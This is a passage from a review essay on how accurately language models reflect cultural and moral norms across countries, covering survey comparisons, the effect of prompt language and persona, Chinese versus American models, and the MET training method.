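Neither of these problems can explain the results for everyday norms, because Eriksson and colleagues' prompts named the society and described both ends of the scale. A prompt that asked for more reasoning might still help. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered without reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini typically reasoned for about 300 tokens, but GPT-5 did only slightly better than the two models that didn't reason.

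*ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that the form of a question can change what a model appears to know. It tested whether 21 models could tell universal norms, such as the ban on torture, from norms specific to one of 49 countries. When models had to label each norm as universal or specific, their main error was calling universal norms specific, which GPT-4.1 did 70% of the time. When they were asked about one country at a time, their main error was linking specific norms to the wrong country, which Llama 4 Maverick did for 33% of those norms.

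Some answers scored as errors in the second version may be correct. For example, the dataset attributes the norm against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice to China. Japan has the same rule for the same reason (it recalls a funeral rite), but a model that linked the norm to Japan would be marked wrong. The 90-society survey avoids this problem because it measures how much each society accepts a behaviour, without assigning the norm to one country.

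Missing knowledge seems the most likely reason the models did badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking and reading. Models from three companies did badly on the same behaviours, which suggests that their training text contains little about these behaviours. Differences in what the text covers would also explain how the small Qwen model in Wang's study, though far weaker than GPT-5, reached a median correlation of 0.52. The European Social Survey covers subjects such as religion, immigration and trust in institutions, and people write about national differences on these far more than about whether people object to someone reading a newspaper at the movies. The comparison is loose, since Wang's figures cover only Europe and come from better samples of people.

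If a model lacks knowledge of a country's norms, the remedy is probably more data rather than a better prompt. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* proposes building simulated respondents from the values that real people reported in surveys, instead of relying on what a model associates with a country's name. This requires survey data from the country, and where good data exist, a model may add little. Wang found that averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries predicted a country's average answers more accurately than either model did, and ranked the countries about as well. Using the same baseline for everyday norms would show whether a model's answers about Zambia are more accurate than the average of its neighbours' survey results.

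### How good is the survey?

The survey's samples do not represent whole populations. The researchers recruited participants through email, social media and survey companies, and the average age was 27. In the average society, 70% of participants were students. The data came from 125 sites, so most of the 90 societies must have had only one. A society's score may therefore reflect the views of one group of students as much as those of the country.

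Eriksson and colleagues checked the samples against nationally representative surveys that included some of the same questions about values. Across societies, the correlation was 0.73 for attitudes to homosexuality, abortion and divorce, 0.74 for gender equality, and 0.85 for belief in God. If the samples reflect everyday norms about as well, a model that predicted every country's norms perfectly would score about 0.73 in this test instead of 1. Gemini's 0.33 would then correspond to about 0.45 against the true national norms, and Claude's 0.23 to about 0.32, which is better but still poor. The samples may reflect everyday norms less well than values, though, and checking this would take nationally representative data on everyday norms.

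Unrepresentative samples could also exaggerate the compression. If one country's sample consists of psychology students and another's of people who answered a social media advertisement, some of the difference between them comes from recruitment. That would increase the survey's spread between societies and make the models' estimates look too similar by comparison. The correction for random noise can't remove this bias, because both halves of a sample share it. The models probably do understate the differences, since compression was only about a half even after the correction, but the true figure could be somewhat higher. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* acknowledges that convenience samples limit any estimate about a whole society.

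## The language of the question and the country of the model

Most people write to a chatbot in their own language and don't say where they live. In the models that researchers have tested, a question in Hindi doesn't seem to bring out Indian norms without further prompting. The models' answers do change with the language, but mostly in ways unrelated to how people differ. Chinese models judge moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people. These models therefore don't seem to have learned each society's norms from text in its language.

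Prompts in local languages did not correct the models' errors in the 48-country study and brought only small gains in the 90-society study. Those prompts named the country, but in several of the studies below the language is the only clue to the country, so those studies mostly measure the model's own judgments.

### The same case in another language

*One Model, Many Morals* translated English moral cases into five other languages and found that models' judgments of the same case, and their reasoning about it, often differed by language. The models may have learned different norms from the text in each language, or they may understand some languages less well.

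*MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points towards weaker understanding. It tested small open models on one of the translated sets, which asks when it is acceptable to break a rule. Qwen3-4B scored 65.6 out of 100 in languages with plenty of training text, such as English and Chinese, and 55.2 in languages with less, such as Hindi. A model that switched to local norms would also score lower, because the expected answer is the same in every language, but it's hard to see why that would happen in Hindi and not in Chinese.

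Translation can also change the question. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) gave ten models two value surveys in 11 languages. They noticed that the German version of the World Values Survey's item on casual sex refers to frequently changing partners, while the Arabic version refers to sex outside a formal relationship. A model given the English version therefore answers a slightly different question from the one Arab respondents answered in Arabic.

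### Moral distances between countries

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested the effect of language alone. They asked GPT-4o-mini 13 questions about whether acts such as divorce and tax cheating are justifiable, using the wording and languages of each country's survey but not naming the country. Where a survey used several languages, they weighted the model's answers by the share of questionnaires in each language.

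They then measured the moral distance between every two countries,

d = √[(1/n) Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²],

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the countries' average answers to question i, and n is the number of questions that both have. If two countries differ by 3 points on divorce, 4 on homosexuality and 0 on tax cheating, the distance is √(25/3), or about 2.9. Vicario and colleagues calculated these distances once from people's answers and once from the model's.

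The model's answers varied considerably between languages, though languages from the same family didn't reliably get similar answers. In the model's version of the world, WEIRD countries were closer to the rest than they are in the surveys, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. The pattern depended on the topic:

| Topic | People's answers | GPT-4o-mini's answers |
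| --- | --- | --- |
| Bribes, tax cheating, fare dodging, false benefit claims | Some differences in strictness | Near-total condemnation in almost every country |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | WEIRD countries more accepting | Close to the WEIRD range everywhere |
| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | Wide variation within both groups | Wide variation, with no strong cultural pattern |
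| Political violence | Low acceptance nearly everywhere | More accepting, with larger differences between countries |

One passage in the paper describes the model as stricter than people outside the WEIRD countries on topics such as homosexuality and abortion. This looks like a slip, because a shift towards WEIRD views would make the model more lenient. The result for political violence shows that the language of the question can also create differences in the model's answers that hardly exist among people.

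Part of the compression comes from the study's design. The model gave one set of answers per language, so Brazil and Portugal get the same answers, and Spain gets almost the same ones as Bolivia. In Kenya, 86% of the questionnaires were in English, so the model's answers for Kenya are mostly the same as its answers for the United States. No model could distinguish these countries by language alone. The test is still realistic, because a Kenyan who asks a chatbot about divorce in English gives it no other information about their country.

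### The morals people and models draw from stories

People also express norms in the lessons they take from stories. One reader of Aesop's fable about the ant and the grasshopper may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries and machine-translated each into 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, for a total of 588. Seven models, prompted to answer as a native speaker from the readers' country, also wrote morals.

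The researchers compared the morals using software that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were. A person's moral was more similar to those written by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash than to those written by other people in the same language group. But the two models' morals also varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

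Wu and Piper see this as a loss of cultural diversity, but their comparison is biased toward that conclusion because each human moral came from a different person, while all of GPT-4o's morals came from one model. The human morals had a similarity of about 0.42 across languages and only 0.011 more within a language (p = 0.054), so individual differences account for nearly all of their variety. One person writing in 14 languages would probably also repeat a favourite theme. A fairer test would measure how much more similar a model's morals are within a language than across languages, and compare that difference with the human 0.011.

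In a separate survey, readers from the same 14 groups made over 2,100 choices between pairs of morals. They preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, whether the human moral came from their own culture or another. They slightly favoured the moral from their own culture when choosing between two human ones.

Readers may have preferred the models' morals because they stated popular values more plainly. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o and Gemini label each moral with any of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. By GPT-4o's labels, 35.9% of human morals expressed none of the ten, compared with 2.6% of the models' morals. Gemini found far fewer such morals in both groups, but it also found them more often among the human ones. For a Korean novel, a Dutch reader wrote that fate always finds you, while GPT-4o praised self-sacrifice. A polished statement of a value that nearly everyone shares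 will appeal to readers in many countries, so their preference is weak evidence that a model has captured how people in any one country read.

### Ten Chinese and ten American models

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (December 2025) published the first large comparison of models by country of origin, *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. They gave the MFQ-2 and 19 World Values Survey questions about how justifiable certain acts are to ten models from American companies, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and ten from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Each model answered in English and in Chinese, with an American persona, a Chinese persona or no persona.

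The researchers standardised each model's and each participant's ratings so that only their relative sizes counted, then compared them using cosine similarity, which for standardised ratings is the same as an ordinary correlation. Standardising also removes differences in how readily people agree with statements, which the 48-country study could not rule out.

All 20 models answered both surveys more like American participants than Chinese participants. When given no persona, the models had similarity scores that were higher for Americans by about 0.18 on the MFQ-2 and 0.30 on the World Values Survey. These gaps appeared even though the researchers compared Chinese participants with the models' answers in Chinese.

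The possible corrections were much smaller. The table shows how much similarity rose when each factor matched the participant's nationality:

| Matching factor | MFQ-2 | World Values Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language of the prompt | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Persona | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Country of the company | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Changing the prompt from English to Chinese makes a model more similar to Chinese participants and less similar to Americans. The gap between the two similarities therefore narrows by twice the figure in the table, or about 0.08 on the World Values Survey. Replacing an American persona with a Chinese one narrows the gap by about the same amount, while building the model in China narrows it by less than 0.02. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, although Chinese participants were less accepting of it than Americans.

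Removing the six care statements from the MFQ-2 shrinks the gap by roughly a third, because Americans and models gave care their highest ratings while Chinese participants rated it about average. On the World Values Survey, models, like Americans, rated homosexuality and casual sex as more acceptable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment and false benefit claims as less acceptable.

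On the MFQ-2, the Chinese participants' average ratings were slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese participants' ratings. Greater disagreement among the Chinese participants could explain this, because any single set of ratings would then match them less well, whatever its cultural content. But it can't fully explain why the models' ratings were closer to Americans', because Haslett and colleagues found that this difference in similarity was larger for every model than for the Chinese average. The World Values Survey doesn't have this problem and is the better evidence.

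A model's origin may matter more for political questions than for these moral ones. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite a 2024 study by Buyl and colleagues in which Western models aligned more with Western political values than Chinese models did. Asking in Chinese also made models more favourable to political figures who support Chinese values.

### Why the answers lean the same way

Haslett and colleagues say they can only speculate about the causes, because companies keep their training data secret. The obvious candidate is English text, which by one estimate makes up about half of the web. A Chinese company that needs as much text as possible will train on a lot of it.

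All ten models in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study, including DeepSeek and Qwen, gave answers closest to those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. These results don't quite fit the idea that the amount of text in a language decides whose values a model reflects. Meta had fine-tuned its Llama model for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese, yet the model's answers matched those from the Netherlands and Japan better than those from India and Brazil. People in the four countries answer the survey alike, so a model that learned American values would match the other three as well. The models' answers therefore seem to reflect one set of values, which doesn't depend much on the languages developers chose for fine-tuning.

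Human feedback could have the same effect. Developers commonly train models to be harmless, and avoiding harm is close to what the MFQ-2 calls care, the foundation that contributes most to the American lean. This would explain why Chinese companies that use the same training method get similar models, even if their raters are Chinese, as they may well be. But aiming for harmlessness doesn't explain the answers on corporal punishment, because people disagree about whether it is harmful. The models' view on that must have come from people, through either the training text or the feedback.

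Chinese models may also have learned from American ones. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the output of GPT models, and some of one DeepSeek model's responses have identified it as GPT-4. Such training could spread American values to Chinese models, but it can't explain how the American models acquired them. If much of a model's Arabic or Hindi training text was translated from English, its answers in those languages may also reflect American norms. Vicario and colleagues mention this possibility but don't test it.

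None of these studies questioned the same model before and after feedback training, which would be the best way to separate the effect of the training text from that of the feedback. Ramezani and Xu's comparison of 12 models suggests that training to follow instructions matters, but it doesn't show that this training caused the lean.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence on whether models lack local knowledge or fail to use it. Models were better at giving locally appropriate answers when the prompt stated the culture than when only the language implied it, and the gap was over 10% in most of the models. The paper also found that adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations, much as Sauter and Schirmer did, could make its answers more local across different languages and tasks. The models therefore have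 at least some local knowledge, and it isn't tied to the local language.

### Naming the culture in the prompt

If models have cultural knowledge they don't use by default, the simplest remedy is to name the culture in the prompt. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that five popular models gave answers closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. It also found that naming another country could reproduce real cultural differences. But the prompts were all in English, so the study couldn't compare naming a culture with using its language.

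Rigouts Terryn and Bulté made that comparison for 11 countries. Their 63 questions came from the World Values Survey and from a survey by Geert Hofstede that measures six dimensions of culture, such as individualism. Some prompts asked the model to reply "from the perspective of a human", and others asked for the perspective of, say, a Turkish person. They repeated every prompt 12 times. These are the average between-society correlations for the ten models:

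| Prompt | Hofstede's dimensions | World Values Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local language, no culture named | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, culture named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, culture named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming the culture did, but naming the culture made them more accurate because the resulting differences were much more like those between people. Changing the language mostly added unrelated variation. This presumably obscured some of the real differences when both methods were used, which made the results worse than naming the culture in English.

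The World Values Survey figures cover 23 questions because the researchers dropped those on which countries barely differ. On subtler questions, such as how important politics is in life, the correlations were often negative. A correlation of 0.44 on this selection is therefore modest.

Naming a culture also doesn't replace the model's default values. The researchers correlated each model's answers to all 23 questions with each country's. When they asked in English for an Indian person's perspective, the average correlation was 0.20 with Indians' answers and 0.72 with Americans'. When they asked for a Dutch perspective, the correlation with Dutch people's answers reached 0.92, but the models were already close to Dutch values.

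The models still understated some large differences between countries. For abortion, the standard deviation across countries was 0.45 times the average rating among people, but only 0.18 times the average rating in models given English prompts that named the culture. A higher average lowers this ratio, so if the models are more accepting on average, the ratio exaggerates how much they understate the differences.

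Stereotypes are another drawback. Asked about an ideal job from a Dutch person's perspective, Gemini described organising bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade". *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* found that answers became less diverse as they became more locally accurate. Naming the culture can bring a model's answers closer to a country's average while making its people sound too alike.

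All ten models in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond better to the same request. However, the much newer models in the 90-society study still predicted differences between societies poorly when the prompt named the society. That study covered everyday norms, which may be harder to predict than values about religion and sex.

### Training a model to reason in the user's language

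Lee and colleagues tried to train language models to reason better about moral questions in several languages. They first built a new test, MCLASH, because they thought direct translation left in too many American details, such as Thanksgiving dinners in Hindi. A language model adapted long English dilemmas to settings where people speak Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay or Spanish, and native speakers corrected the results. Amazon, for example, might become the Korean company Naver. The test has 1,852 situations, each paired with descriptions of characters who hold particular values.

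The model has to judge the case as the character would. In one English case, an ethics commission reprimands an Oregon fire chief over wood from trees that off-duty firefighters had cut down. The character cares about ethical conduct in public service but also about forgiving honest mistakes, so the correct answer is "ambiguous" when the model is asked whether punishing the chief is acceptable.

The prompting method, MET, first has the model pick relevant considerations from a list of 37 drawn from philosophy and psychology, such as rights, care for others or duties to an institution. The model then reasons from them in the user's language. In the fire chief's case, Qwen3-4B picked ten considerations but used only two, and wrongly answered that punishment was acceptable.

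To correct this, the researchers generated 500 new scenarios per language, each with five characters whose stated values determine the right answer. The model answered them, and the researchers trained it on its own reasoning from the cases it got right. They call this version MET-D. The scores are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the answers "yes", "no" and "ambiguous":

| Model | Ordinary prompt | MET prompting only | MET-D |
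| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.81 | 58.75 | 62.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.70 | 61.29 | 64.04 |
| Gemma3-4B | 60.95 | 57.11 | 64.75 |

Prompting alone did not help on this test and lowered Gemma's score. MET-D raised scores by an average of 3.71 points on MCLASH and 4.23 points on the translated rule-breaking cases. The largest gain was 12.94 points, for Qwen3-8B in Malay.

Every model in the table had to reason in the language of the question, which by itself lowered the untrained Qwen3-4B's score by 2.17 points. Compared with ordinary use, where the untrained model is free to choose its language, MET-D gained only about two points. MET-D did make the reasoning easier for users to check, because the share written in their own language rose by 62 percentage points.

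Most of the improvement also didn't depend on the list of moral considerations. Training without the list still produced about two-thirds of the total gain, bringing Qwen3-4B to 61.37. Lee and colleagues argue that the most helpful considerations reflect each culture. For example, they link the benefit of contractarianism in Korean and Chinese to Confucian ideas of mutual obligation. But contractarianism is also a central tradition in Western philosophy, and an explanation that researchers choose after seeing the results is weak evidence.

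The training experiments suggest that the models learned more about language than about culture. Training on Korean improved results in Hindi by 2.1 points, and training on Hindi did the same for Korean. The two cultures differ greatly, but both languages put the verb at the end of the sentence. Training on Korean or Chinese improved results in the other little or not at all, although the two cultures share a Confucian heritage.

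MET-D therefore makes models more accurate at working out what follows from values supplied in the prompt. This helps people who explain their own values to a chatbot. It doesn't show that a model agrees more with people in Korea or Malaysia, because the right answers weren't based on surveys of Koreans or Malaysians. Ramezani and Xu did aim for agreement with particular countries when they trained on survey answers. To test whether MET-D also increases such agreement, researchers could give the trained models the World Values Survey in Korean, without describing a character, and compare their answers with those of Korean respondents.
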